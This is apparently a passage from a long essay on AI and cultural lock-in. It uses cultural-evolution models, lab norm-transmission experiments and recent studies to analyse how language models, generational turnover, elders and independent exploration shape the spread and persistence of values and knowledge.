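The best recent evidence suggests that language models describe national values fairly accurately, but as they were several years earlier. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since the 1980s. The comparison used surveys of 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023.

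Daryani and colleagues asked each model how a country's people would answer ten survey questions, on subjects such as religion, national pride and the qualities children should learn. They placed the survey results and the models' answers on the same two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance, participation and quality of life.

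The models came closest to mirroring when the question named only the country. Their answers were then on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's most recent survey result, compared with the 0.40 units between the average country and the centre of the map.

However, the models' answers often resembled older surveys. Claude's answers best matched the most recent survey in only 36 per cent of countries, GPT's in 42 per cent, and Gemini's and Qwen's in about 57 per cent. On average, the best-matching survey was between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. The latest surveys are at least three years old, so the models may be further behind the present. But a general bias in a model's answers can also move them towards an older survey result, which could explain some of the apparent delay.

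The models also understated change. In ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, they reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement, depending on the model. Six other countries had reversed direction. For these, the models reproduced both a sharp turn at the right time and at least half of the distance travelled in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the question barely changed their accuracy.

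A delay of a few years matters little if the AI eventually catches up. In the three-source model with a mirroring AI and 2 per cent turnover, a seven-year delay would lengthen the time to halve a deviation from 346 years to about 375, and a 50-year delay would lengthen it to about 560. The AI would have the same effect as a frozen one only if it never caught up.

The evidence on whether models amplify the majority's values is weaker. Daryani and colleagues found that models made countries seem more alike, placing them closer together on the map than the survey does, in three of eight combinations of model and dimension. The effect was strongest for Claude on the traditional–secular dimension, where differences between countries were 65 per cent as large as in the survey. But these results compare national averages, so they do not show whether a model amplifies the majority's values within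 a country.

More basically, the evidence is limited because describing values is different from passing them on. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to obey a parent's wishes about marriage wants advice, not an estimate of how their compatriots would answer a survey. A model could estimate those survey answers correctly and still give everyone the same advice. When Daryani and colleagues asked about "a population of adults" without naming a country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from countries' actual positions, which is farther than an answer at the centre of the map would have been.

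Earlier studies reviewed by Daryani and colleagues found that models' answers often resembled opinions in the United States and in other English-speaking or Protestant European countries. In a small country that supplies little training data, local people would have almost no influence on such an AI, so it could act as if it were frozen. It might weaken the local consensus while making countries more alike. Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the population studied, because the country would be changing while the world as a whole lost alternatives.

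### Values that need no successors

Unlike values held only by people, values stored in a computer can last without new people to adopt them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could for this reason make lock-in far more durable than any in history. Founders of past institutions died, and their successors reinterpreted their aims. Digital information can last much longer, because computers can keep many copies and correct errors by comparing them. An institution run by AGI could store a detailed version of its original values, check later decisions against it and restore those values if its systems began to drift from them.

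If an AI could be kept the same, replacing every person in the population would not change what it taught. Newcomers could still disagree with it and would still find alternatives by exploring on their own. But the AI would outlast each generation of dissenters, so every new generation would have to rediscover those alternatives or learn them from other people.

This argument concerns what would be possible, and it depends on somebody choosing to preserve the values and having the power to keep them in use. Today's developers do nearly the opposite, since they regularly replace and retrain their models. The results of Daryani and colleagues suggest that models take in newer information about values, though late and incompletely. An old model kept in storage has no influence on newcomers who consult its successor.

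A new model will have different values from the one it replaces only if it learns from a different source. Developers could pass the same values from one model to the next by training each version to follow the same written principles, or by training it partly on the previous version's output. They could also change a model's values overnight for all its users, which no society can do by replacing people. If most newcomers learn from AI, their values may therefore depend more on how developers train the next model than on how quickly one generation of people replaces another.

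## What happens when newcomers learn mainly from elders?

Elders pass on the values they hold at the time they teach. This slows the spread of an AI's values but usually does not stop it, because each cohort that has learned from the AI later teaches the next one. How long the delay lasts depends on how newcomers choose among elders and how much they also find out for themselves.

### Copying one elder or following most of them

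If 70 per cent of elders hold value A, the rest hold value B, and each newcomer copies one elder at random, about 70 per cent of newcomers also end up with A. This is unbiased copying, in which the chance of adopting a value equals its share among the available role models. Copying a parent gives the same result on average if people who hold A have as many children per person as people who hold B.

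Parents may matter more for values than for other traits. Fogarty and colleagues cite earlier research on Stanford students, in which parents accounted for more than 80 per cent of the transmission of religious beliefs and political leanings. For tastes in entertainment, more than 60 per cent of transmission came from people other than parents.

Conformist copying instead gives the majority an extra advantage, as the amplifying AI does in the three-source model. For example, each newcomer might ask three random elders and side with the majority of them. If 70 per cent of elders hold A, the probability of finding at least two who hold it is

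0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If each later cohort learns from the one before it in the same way, the share holding A rises to 88, 96 and then 99.5 per cent. Conformist learning can therefore turn a 70 per cent majority into near-unanimity in four cohorts without any AI, whereas unbiased copying would leave it at about 70 per cent.

### A planted norm that outlived its founders

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested in the laboratory whether elders could preserve an arbitrary belief. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move, and asked people how far it had moved. MacNeil and Sherif described this experiment and reported a similar one of their own in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976).

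In the condition with the most confederates, Jacobs and Campbell placed one real participant with three confederates, who all claimed that the light moved 15 to 16 inches. People judging without confederates estimated about 4 inches. After each round, one confederate left and a new participant took the empty place, so by the fourth round only real participants remained. The experimenters then kept replacing participants one at a time.

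The exaggerated estimates survived for several replacements after the last confederate had left, so people who had learned the norm were teaching it to others. But the estimates fell steadily towards 4 inches. The number of confederates made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the strongest conditions might keep the norm undiminished.

The norm decayed because newcomers could also look at the light. Each one gave estimates a little closer to 4 inches than those of the people they learned from, and the next newcomer learned from these lower estimates. Suppose each newcomer learns only from the previous one and closes a fifth of the gap between that person's estimate and 4 inches. Starting from 15 inches, the estimate falls to 12.8 after one newcomer and 7.6 after five, even though no newcomer rejects the tradition.

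MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had decayed so quickly because it was far from what people saw and unnaturally narrow. Their own confederates gave estimates over a wider range, either 9 to 15 inches or 15 to 21. The participants, boys aged 16 to 19, again sat in groups of four, and the experiment continued for eight rounds after the last confederate left.

| Round without confederates | Average estimate, planted range 9–15 inches | Average estimate, planted range 15–21 inches |
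|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Fourth | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Eighth | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Groups that never had confederates averaged 4.6 inches in their eighth round. If the longest-serving member left each time, by the fourth round nobody in the group had ever heard a confederate. Yet 72 per cent of estimates still fell within the planted range in the groups where that range was 9–15 inches, compared with 5 per cent where it was 15–21 inches. By the eighth round, typical estimates no longer differed significantly among the three kinds of group. An arbitrary norm therefore lasted longer if it was closer to what people would have seen for themselves, although each condition had only two groups.

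The elders in these groups changed their estimates too. Between the first and second rounds without confederates, the share of estimates in the 15–21 range fell from 63 to 28 per cent. The newcomer in the second round placed 23 per cent of their estimates in that range. Even if the person who left had placed all of theirs there, replacing one of four members would have lowered the group's share by only 19 points. At least 16 points of the drop must therefore have come from members who stayed.

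A later experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, used a game instead of an illusion. Three players, who could not communicate, each chose a number so that the three numbers would add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. Groups that started with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, even though others were equally easy. However, the experimenters themselves taught each newcomer the group's procedure, so this is weaker evidence of what elders can preserve.

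In both experiments, arbitrary traditions decayed when something outside the group worked against them, either the look of the light or the awkwardness of the procedure. Values may lack such a check. MacNeil and Sherif note that English spelling has stayed highly arbitrary for centuries, and that political and religious attitudes can persist for generations after they stop serving the people who hold them. They acknowledge that people are far less personally involved in judging a light than in politics or religion. If nothing outside a group works against a value, elders may preserve it much longer than these groups preserved their estimates.

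### When elders are worth copying

Newcomers have a reason to prefer learning from elders if elders are more likely to be right. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) presents a model in which one behaviour suits the current environment and helps people survive. At each step, the environment changes with probability u, after which that behaviour no longer helps anyone. Young individuals either work out what to do for themselves or copy one of two adults.

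Age has two opposite effects in this model. Older adults' behaviour has had more time to become outdated, because adults do not learn in the main version. But adults with the right behaviour survive more often, so those who reach old age are more likely to have had it. Deffner and McElreath call this second effect demographic filtering.

Let p be the share of young individuals who acquire the right behaviour, and let σ be the chance of surviving a step without it divided by the chance of surviving with it. If the size of the population is roughly constant, older adults are better adapted than younger ones when

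p < 1 − u/(1 − σ).

For example, suppose that 93 per cent of individuals with the right behaviour survive each step, compared with 85 per cent of the others. If the environment has a 1 per cent chance of changing per step, older adults are better adapted than the young as long as fewer than 88 per cent of the young get the behaviour right. If the chance of change is 5 per cent, the limit drops to 42 per cent. If it is above about 8.6 per cent, older adults are never better adapted.

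In simulations, meeting this condition was not enough for a strong preference for elders to evolve. In a stable environment almost everyone already had the right behaviour, so it hardly mattered whom the young copied. The strong preference evolved widely only when copying sometimes failed, for example in 30 per cent of attempts. When the environment changed fairly often, selection favoured copying younger adults, who were more likely to have learned since the last change.

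Demographic filtering is a poor guide to good values because it favours values that help people survive. If a government kills its critics, obedience will be common among the old, but this does not make obedience admirable. Most values probably have little effect on survival, and for those values the model gives no reason to expect elders to hold better ones.

Turnover may also affect how much newcomers copy. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *The importance of life history and population regulation*, found that high birth and death rates favour social learning, while long lives favour learning for oneself. The three-source model leaves out this effect because it keeps the mixture of sources fixed at every turnover rate. But natural selection changes learning habits over many generations, so their result is weak evidence of how people will respond to AI in the coming decades.

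*When to learn from elders or peers* (2026) explains the choice between elders and peers as a trade-off between how much potential role models know and how easy they are to reach. By that reasoning, a chatbot available at any hour could displace elders even among young people who think elders know more.

### Parents, other elders and the pool of role models

In the model of Fogarty and colleagues, people keep learning until old age and never lose a trait they have learned, so the trait is most common among older people. Children who learn from their parents therefore have a better-informed group of teachers than children who learn from their peers. This advantage would shrink if the world changed so fast that older knowledge became useless.

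Whether the trait spreads better through parents or through other people also depends on what it does. If it increases the number of children people have, it gains more from parental teaching, because it is more common among parents than in the population as a whole. If it helps people of all ages survive, it becomes more common throughout the population and gains more when children learn from others. These results hold for several starting age structures but not for extremely uneven ones.

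A trait can spread by changing whom children learn from. Fogarty and colleagues give the example of farming, which may leave parents less time with their children, who then learn more from other people. In the simulations, a trait that shifted children towards the more effective route of learning could spread further even if it lowered the birth rate. Schooling may work this way. Reliance on chatbots could too, if parents who use chatbots leave more of their children's education to them.

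Learning only from older people reduced variety in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* because it left newcomers with fewer role models. Kandler and colleagues also found that newcomers inherited less variety when they could copy only the latest entrants. But when people stayed in the population for an average of 50 steps, letting newcomers copy anyone who had entered in the last 20 steps produced samples much like those from unrestricted copying.

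Kandler and colleagues found that when newcomers learned only from recent entrants, older variants remained visible until the last people who held them died. Surveys of the population still include these elders, even though nobody copies them. A society whose young have stopped learning from elders can therefore appear to hold a wider range of values than it is passing on.

Such surveys also reveal little about how people learn. When newcomers copied only the latest entrants, a standard statistical test often classified unbiased copying as biased. A machine-learning classifier had a lower rate of this error, but it failed to detect strong biases in the same populations. Kandler and colleagues recommend following a population over time to distinguish biased from unbiased copying.

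### Newcomers who start from current opinion

The models so far leave out stubbornness, which can make turnover produce agreement instead of preventing it. *Social Effects in Science* (Martins, 2009) simulates about a thousand scientists on a grid who choose between a correct theory, A, and an incorrect one, B. Each scientist has a score and supports A if it is positive. The score rises by one each time the scientist sees a neighbour who supports A and falls by one if the neighbour supports B. A scientist who has seen B's supporters 50 more times than A's will therefore take a long time to persuade.

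If nobody leaves and scientists learn only from each other, neighbours who agree keep reinforcing each other's views. Both theories survive in clusters of scientists who become more and more certain.

Martins then replaced randomly chosen scientists with newcomers who had only weak opinions. When newcomers were equally likely to start with either theory, the population never reached consensus. When their chance of starting with theory A equalled its current share of support, high death rates could bring everyone to the same theory, even without any experiments.

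Turnover can therefore create a consensus that a closed population would not reach, probably because each death in a minority cluster removes someone whom no neighbour could persuade and brings in someone who can still be persuaded. Newcomers who start evenly split prevent this consensus by constantly bringing back the less popular theory, as explorers do in the three-source model.

Martins also let some scientists run experiments, which always favoured A. At each interaction, an experimenter consults an experiment with probability ρ and a random neighbour otherwise. If one of four neighbours supports A and three support B, the average change in the experimenter's score is

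ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − 3)/4 = (3ρ − 1)/2,

which is positive only if ρ is above one third. This matched the simulations, in which only 1 per cent of scientists supported A at the start and newcomers followed current opinion. When experimenters gave their own results enough weight, replacing old scientists helped A to spread. When ρ was well below one third, A never took over, and in several runs its few supporters abandoned it.

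Views do not necessarily change when the elders who hold them retire. If newcomers take their first opinions from the remaining elders and evidence has little influence, a mistaken consensus can outlast everyone who first held it.

### How long elders can hold off an AI's values

Elders can delay the spread of an AI's values in the same way, but only while their own values differ from the AI's. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. A population has two cohorts, the young and the elders. Every 30 years the elders die, the young become elders and a new cohort enters. Everyone holds value B at first, and then an AI appears that always passes on value A.

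Suppose that 40 per cent of each new cohort learn from the AI and 60 per cent copy a random elder. In the first cohort, 40 per cent hold A. All their elders still hold B, so everyone who copied an elder holds B too. But when this cohort become elders, 40 per cent of them pass on A. In the second cohort, the share holding A is therefore

40% + 60% × 40% = 64%.

After t cohorts, the share holding B is 0.6^t. The table compares this case with three others. In two of them, elders also consult the AI, and a quarter of those who hold B switch to A before they teach anyone. In the third, the AI disappears after teaching the second cohort, and all later newcomers copy elders.

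| New cohort | Share holding A if only the young use the AI | If only elders use it | If both use it | If only the young use it, until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Second | 64% | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| Third | 78% | 58% | 91% | 64% |
| Fourth | 87% | 68% | 96% | 64% |
| Fifth | 92% | 76% | 98% | 64% |

If only the young use the AI, B falls below 10 per cent in the fifth cohort, which enters 120 years after the first. Without elders, B would have disappeared among newcomers at once. By the fourth cohort, more people have learned A from an elder (47 per cent) than from the AI (40 per cent). Most of the AI's influence then reaches newcomers indirectly, through elders who may never mention the AI.

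Keeping the young away from the AI does not stop A from spreading if their elders use it. A still reaches three quarters of the fifth cohort, although none of them learned directly from the AI. Removing the AI does not bring B back either, because elders pass on what they learned from the AI as faithfully as they passed on B.

The delay can be much longer if few newcomers learn from the AI. If only 10 per cent do so and elders do not use it, B does not fall below 10 per cent until the 22nd cohort, more than 600 years after the first. For decades to come, some elders will also be people who grew up without chatbots. Someone who was 20 when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will turn 80 in 2082. But many of these people use chatbots themselves, so their values may change.

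Conformist copying can turn this delay into a lasting barrier. Suppose again that only the young use the AI, but that newcomers who learn from elders ask three of them and follow the majority. If a share a of newcomers learn from the AI, the share x holding A stops changing when

x = a + (1 − a)x²(3 − 2x).

One solution is x = 1, at which everyone holds A. Any others must satisfy

2(1 − a)x² − (1 − a)x + a = 0,

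which has real solutions only if a is at most one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Below that limit, the elders' majority keeps overruling the AI. If 10 per cent of newcomers learn from the AI, A levels off at about 17 per cent of the population and goes no further. Under unbiased copying, it would eventually have spread to everyone.

Above the limit, conformity first slows the spread of the AI's value and then speeds it up. If 15 per cent of newcomers learn from the AI, A becomes the majority value in the 10th cohort, compared with the 5th under unbiased copying. But it reaches 95 per cent in the 14th cohort instead of the 19th, because conformist newcomers favour A once it is the majority value.

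If only 5 per cent of newcomers learn from the AI, A levels off at about 6 per cent. The population avoids lock-in to A because the elders' majority keeps it locked in to B, which is no benefit if B is a harmful value, such as the acceptance of slavery. The same calculation applies if reformers take the AI's place. B will keep its majority unless they teach more than a ninth of each new cohort or persuade some of the elders.

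## What happens when newcomers find out for themselves?

Newcomers who explore independently can replace knowledge that copying has lost or left out of date. But exploring takes effort, and other people can copy the results without exploring themselves. AI makes copying easier still, so the share of newcomers who explore may shrink as AI improves. Exploring can also bring back values that a population has lost, but whether it leads people to better values is much less clear.

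### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers published the standard model of this problem in 1988, and Le restates it in simple terms. In the model, one behaviour suits the environment best. Each generation, the environment changes with probability u, and a different behaviour becomes best. Every generation dies and a new one replaces it.

A newcomer can either explore or copy a random member of the previous generation. Exploring always finds the best behaviour but carries a penalty c, while copying carries no penalty. A copier is right only if the person they copied was right and the environment has not changed since.

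Let the best behaviour be worth 1, and let h be the share of newcomers who explore. Explorers earn 1 − c. In the long run, a copier is right with probability

a = (1 − u)h/[1 − (1 − u)(1 − h)],

which is also the copier's average payoff. The table applies this formula to an environment that changes in 5 per cent of generations (u = 0.05), with an exploration cost of 0.3.

| Share who explore | Explorer's payoff | Copier's payoff | Average payoff |
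|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 12.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Newcomers tend to adopt whichever strategy has had the higher payoff. When more than 12.3 per cent of the population explores, copying has the higher payoff and spreads. Exploring has the higher payoff below that level, so the population settles at 12.3 per cent explorers, with an average payoff of 0.70. The average would also be 0.70 if copying were impossible and everyone explored. Free copying therefore spreads without making the population better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

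The population would do better if half of it explored, but nobody gains from being one of the extra explorers, because the benefit goes to later generations, who get something worth copying.

The paradox depends on the assumption that copying helps only by sparing people the effort of exploring. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in reply to Rogers, according to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*. They showed that copying can benefit a population if it also makes people's own exploration easier and more accurate.

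A changing environment also alters the role of turnover. In the three-source model, the turnover rate cancelled out of the end point. It no longer does so if the right answer changes at a pace of its own. Suppose that only newcomers learn, that they replace a share d of the population each year, and that a share m of them explore while the rest copy. Extending Rogers' reasoning to this case, as an illustration and not a published result, gives the long-run share of people who are right:

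dm/[1 − (1 − u)(1 − dm)].

If the environment has a 1 per cent chance of changing each year, turnover is 2 per cent a year and a tenth of newcomers explore, only 17 per cent of people are right on average. Doubling either turnover or the share of newcomers who explore raises this to 29 per cent. If all newcomers explore, with turnover still at 2 per cent, it reaches 67 per cent. Turnover helps because it replaces people who learned before the last change with people who may learn after it, but it does not help if no newcomers explore.

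### An AI that learns from everyone

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to a simulation of this kind. Collins and colleagues published a journal version in 2026.

The simulation follows 1,000 people for 200,000 steps, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that the best behaviour changes. People who have the best behaviour survive a step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. Newcomers replace those who die and adopt the survivors' learning strategies. Exploring can fail in this version, and it succeeds with probability 0.627 after allowing for the penalty for exploring. If everyone explores, the population's average success is 0.627 × 0.93, or about 0.58.

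The AI is a mirroring AI because its knowledge is set to the population's average at the end of every step. People can explore, copy another person or learn from the AI, which takes no effort. The long-run average is still 0.58. Making learning from the AI easier or more reliable than copying a person does not change that average, because the AI contains only what explorers have found and its convenience draws people away from exploring.

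Collins and colleagues then looked for solutions. Blocking access to the AI whenever people had better odds exploring for themselves made them rely on it much less, but the average stayed the same.

Checking the AI's answers worked better. People consult the AI, test its answer and explore for themselves if the answer fails. Researchers call this critical social learning. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time and exploring succeeds 62.7 per cent of the time, someone who does this is right with probability

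1 − 0.42 × 0.373 = 0.84.

In the simulations, checking raised the population's average at every rate of environmental change tested, though it helped less when the environment changed very fast. The formula assumes that people always recognise a wrong answer. Collins and colleagues cite research in which people believed incorrect output from language models, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

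Infrequent updates to the AI lowered the population's average, especially when the environment changed quickly, but beyond a certain frequency, updating it more often made little difference. By contrast, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that an AI can retrain too quickly. Nobody in that model gathers new evidence, whereas explorers in the simulation by Collins and colleagues keep finding out what has changed. Frequent retraining is useful to the extent that people have learned something new since the last update.

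Collins and colleagues also let the AI explore. When exploring took little effort, an AI that did it successfully raised the population's average substantially, even if people did not check its answers. One that often reached wrong conclusions lowered the average unless people checked.

In a final set of simulations, relying on the AI made people worse at exploring. Each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of exploring successfully fell by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. Even with checking, the population did worse than it had without this effect. When people could also learn from each other, at a greater penalty than learning from the AI, they gradually moved away from the AI and kept a high average. Phasing out the AI also allowed a population that had declined to recover.

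Turnover might help here too, if newcomers arrive able to explore. But a child who has always had an AI to ask may never develop that ability, and the simulation does not include this possibility.

### Fresh knowledge in a series of models

A newer AI model often learns partly from text that an older one wrote. Le describes what such a series of models retains, using one equation for each fact. The equation needs three quantities:

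- φ is the probability that fresh human text contains the fact.
- σ is the probability that text from the previous model passes it on correctly.
- u is the probability that the fact changes between one model and the next.

A model knows the fact if fresh text supplies it. Otherwise the previous model must have known it and passed it on, and the fact must still be true. The share of facts that the models know therefore settles at

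q* = φ/[1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)].

Suppose that fresh text supplies 10 per cent of facts, copying is perfect and 2 per cent of facts change between models. Then

q* = 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.85.

A small supply of fresh knowledge therefore keeps most facts current. Without it, the share of current facts would halve about every 34 models and tend to zero. In the example, the models still have answers for the other 15 per cent of facts, but those answers are out of date. If instead facts never change but copying fails 10 per cent of the time, the models have answers for only 53 per cent of facts and none for the rest.

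Le's word-prediction models, described earlier, fit the second case. They kept 49 per cent of the rare words in Darwin's book when a tenth of each training set was fresh. The fresh tenth alone contained only 15 per cent of them, so most of the surviving words had passed through earlier models.

The way developers select machine-written text can undo this. When Le trained models entirely on generated text and kept only the sentences that most resembled human text, 2 or 3 per cent of the rare words survived, compared with 20 per cent without selection. Le compares such filters to conformist copying, because they favour whatever is typical. They might also remove unusual moral views from training data, even if their designers only wanted to remove errors.

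To study outdated knowledge, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them to other cities between generations of a small language model. Each new model trained on a mixture of current facts and text from its predecessor. Some series restarted from the same original model every time, while others continued training the previous model and so kept its weights, or internal settings. The table shows the results when current facts made up 30 per cent of the training text.

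| People who move between models | Restarted models: correct (outdated) | Models with inherited weights: correct (outdated) | Models trained only on fresh text: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

Models with inherited weights retained more information, including more outdated facts. Le compares inherited weights to an individual's memory. Similarly, an elder who has lived in one place for decades knows more about it than a new arrival does, but also has more outdated beliefs about it.

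Series without restarts gave more outdated answers mostly because their models knew more in general. The ratio of outdated to correct answers was about the same with and without restarts. Restarting a model removed correct and outdated knowledge in similar proportions, because the new model still learned from its predecessor's text. Replacing people who mostly copy each other could have a similar result.

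### How many people must keep exploring

The fresh text in these experiments came from a book or from Le's invented world, so it never ran out. In reality, people have to write it, and those who can ask an AI may not bother to find things out for themselves. Le therefore combines the series of models with Rogers' choice between exploring and copying. People either explore at a cost c or ask the current model for free, and the next model learns from what they write.

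If both choices exist in the long run, they must pay equally well, so the AI's accuracy settles at 1 − c. An AI in this model is only as reliable as it needs to be to compete with exploring. When exploring costs 0.3, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, regardless of its design. If a share s of the training text comes directly from the previous model, the share of people who must keep exploring is

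h* = (1 − c)[1 − (1 − u)σ]/{(1 − s)(1 − u)[1 − (1 − c)σ]}.

With perfect copying and no text written directly by models, this is the share in Rogers' model, which was 12.3 per cent in the earlier example. If models write 60 per cent of the training text, it rises to 31 per cent, because each explorer's findings make up a smaller part of what the next model learns. Even if facts never change, some people must explore to replace what imperfect copying loses. If copying loses 10 per cent of facts and models write none of the text, that takes 19 per cent of people.

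A population needs more explorers when its AI reports the majority view than when it repeats views in proportion to how common they are. In Le's simulation, with facts that change in 5 per cent of generations, the fresh share of the text had to be 32 per cent with the majority-reporting AI, compared with 12 per cent with the proportional one. A newly discovered fact starts as a minority view, and the majority-reporting AI does not pass it on until most people hold it.

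The conclusion that nobody gains from the AI assumes that exploration has the same cost for everybody. When Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6 across people, those with low costs kept exploring and the others gained from asking the AI. The average payoff rose from 0.70 without the AI to 0.84 with it.

Checking helps in this model too. If checking reduces a person's payoff by 0.05 and exploring reduces it by 0.3, the population settles on a mixture of people who check and people who ask without checking, with an average payoff of 0.93. This mixture is stable because the AI becomes less accurate when fewer people check, which makes checking worthwhile again. Le has not tested these predictions with real users.

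### When AI makes learning less worthwhile

In Le's model, people on average lose nothing by having an AI. Two economic models are more pessimistic because they assume that people's own efforts also benefit others, who lose that benefit when people with an AI make less effort.

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) consider pairs of people who share the benefits of joint work, such as a report. Each person can do their part unaided, use AI or do nothing. AI saves effort, but the quality of its work falls as more people use it, because future models are then trained on more AI-generated material.

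Suppose people would do the work even without AI, and that AI's quality falls steeply enough that some continue to work unaided. Someone who uses AI then saves some effort but loses as much from the poorer result, so they are no better off than someone who works unaided. Their partner shares the poorer result without saving any effort. Baumann and colleagues prove that in this situation introducing AI always lowers the average payoff. With the values in their main example, half the population uses AI and the average falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

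AI raises the average payoff for tasks that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine conversations. But Baumann and colleagues show that the habit of using AI for these tasks can spread to work where it causes harm.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether such incentives could destroy a society's shared knowledge altogether. In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work (general knowledge) and what is wrong with a particular patient (specific knowledge). Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who learn about their own case also add slightly to everyone's general knowledge, but they get no reward for that contribution.

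The AI supplies specific knowledge, so people make less effort to learn. General knowledge gradually goes out of date, and the reduced effort no longer fully renews it. As general knowledge declines, specific knowledge becomes less useful, which discourages effort further.

Whether general knowledge can disappear completely depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The cost of effort e is e^α/α, where α is above 1. Total collapse is possible if

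α − 1 < 1/4.

This means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4 per cent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², but the effort people actually make is proportional to X^(1/[2(α − 1)]). If α is 1.2, the second exponent is 2.5. When knowledge falls to a tenth of its level, the effort required then falls to a hundredth, but actual effort falls to about a three-hundredth, and the shortfall grows until no general knowledge is left.

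When the condition holds, a society with enough general knowledge can still keep it. A more accurate AI raises the amount needed, and above a certain accuracy no amount is enough. When effort responds less strongly, AI can reduce general knowledge but not eliminate it.

The population in this model is as open as possible, since a completely new group replaces the old one at every step. Turnover does not prevent collapse, because each new group inherits the same shrinking stock of knowledge and has even less reason to add to it.

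### Objections to the collapse model

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this model has no elders, because its generations never overlap, and argues that including them would change its results. Elders who taught out of affection or duty would be a source of knowledge that did not depend on incentives. But general knowledge in the model goes out of date, so teaching what is already known could only delay its loss, and somebody would still have to explore.

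Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise several further objections. The most important is that nobody has measured how strongly people's efforts respond to AI, although the main result depends on it. The response probably varies widely. For example, doctors and lawyers may keep learning even when an AI answers well, because they have licences and reputations to protect.

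The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi discuss, found that questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private conversations. They may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems.

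Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, as the program AlphaFold did when it predicted protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection with an extension of their model in which AI generates knowledge itself. In that extension, some general knowledge survives a collapse, though people's withdrawal still does damage. How much survives depends on how much the AI can discover without human help.

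Kallel and El Louadi expect AI recommendations to become less accurate after a collapse, and call this the model's most distinctive prediction. Testing it would not settle the matter, because the prediction follows from their own simplified version of the model. In the main version of the original model, the AI remains just as accurate, but its advice is useless to people who lack the general knowledge to apply it.

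Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making AI recommendations less precise so that people keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company has a reason to make its product worse. Both teams favour better ways of pooling what people discover, which always raises welfare in the model.

### Can exploration correct a value?

Exploration is useful in all these models because there is something to find. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation has a single best behaviour for everyone, although human societies are diverse and a shared picture of the world may over-represent some cultures. People disagree about what counts as a correct answer to a question about values, and about whether there is one.

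People who explore can bring back a lost value whether or not it is correct. A fact is outdated when the world no longer matches it, but there is no agreed test for when a value is outdated. Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether obedience to parents is outdated or timeless.

Facts can still correct some values. A person who supports long prison sentences because they believe the sentences deter crime may reconsider on learning that they do not. The same evidence gives them no reason to change if they support long sentences because they believe criminals deserve to suffer.

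Values also lack the feedback that keeps some people exploring in Rogers' model. There, a copier with an outdated behaviour does worse, which eventually makes exploring attractive again. But people who hold a harmful value may not suffer from it. Slaveholders profited from the acceptance of slavery, while other people suffered from it.

A change to the earlier example illustrates how much this could matter, though it is not a published result. Suppose a right answer exists, but people bear only a share v of the loss from being wrong. Copying and exploring then do equally well when the copiers' accuracy is 1 − c/v.

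| Share of the cost people bear | Copiers who are right | People who explore |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 3.5% |
| 30% or less | None in the long run | None |

If people bear half the loss from their mistakes, the share who explore falls by more than two-thirds. If they bear no more than 30 per cent of it, exploring is never worth the 0.3 they give up to do it, so they stop.

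The earlier condition for a small majority to grow into a large one, a(k − 1) > m, treats the share who explore, m, as fixed. If a more convenient AI reduces that share, a population can meet the condition even though the AI favours the majority no more than before.

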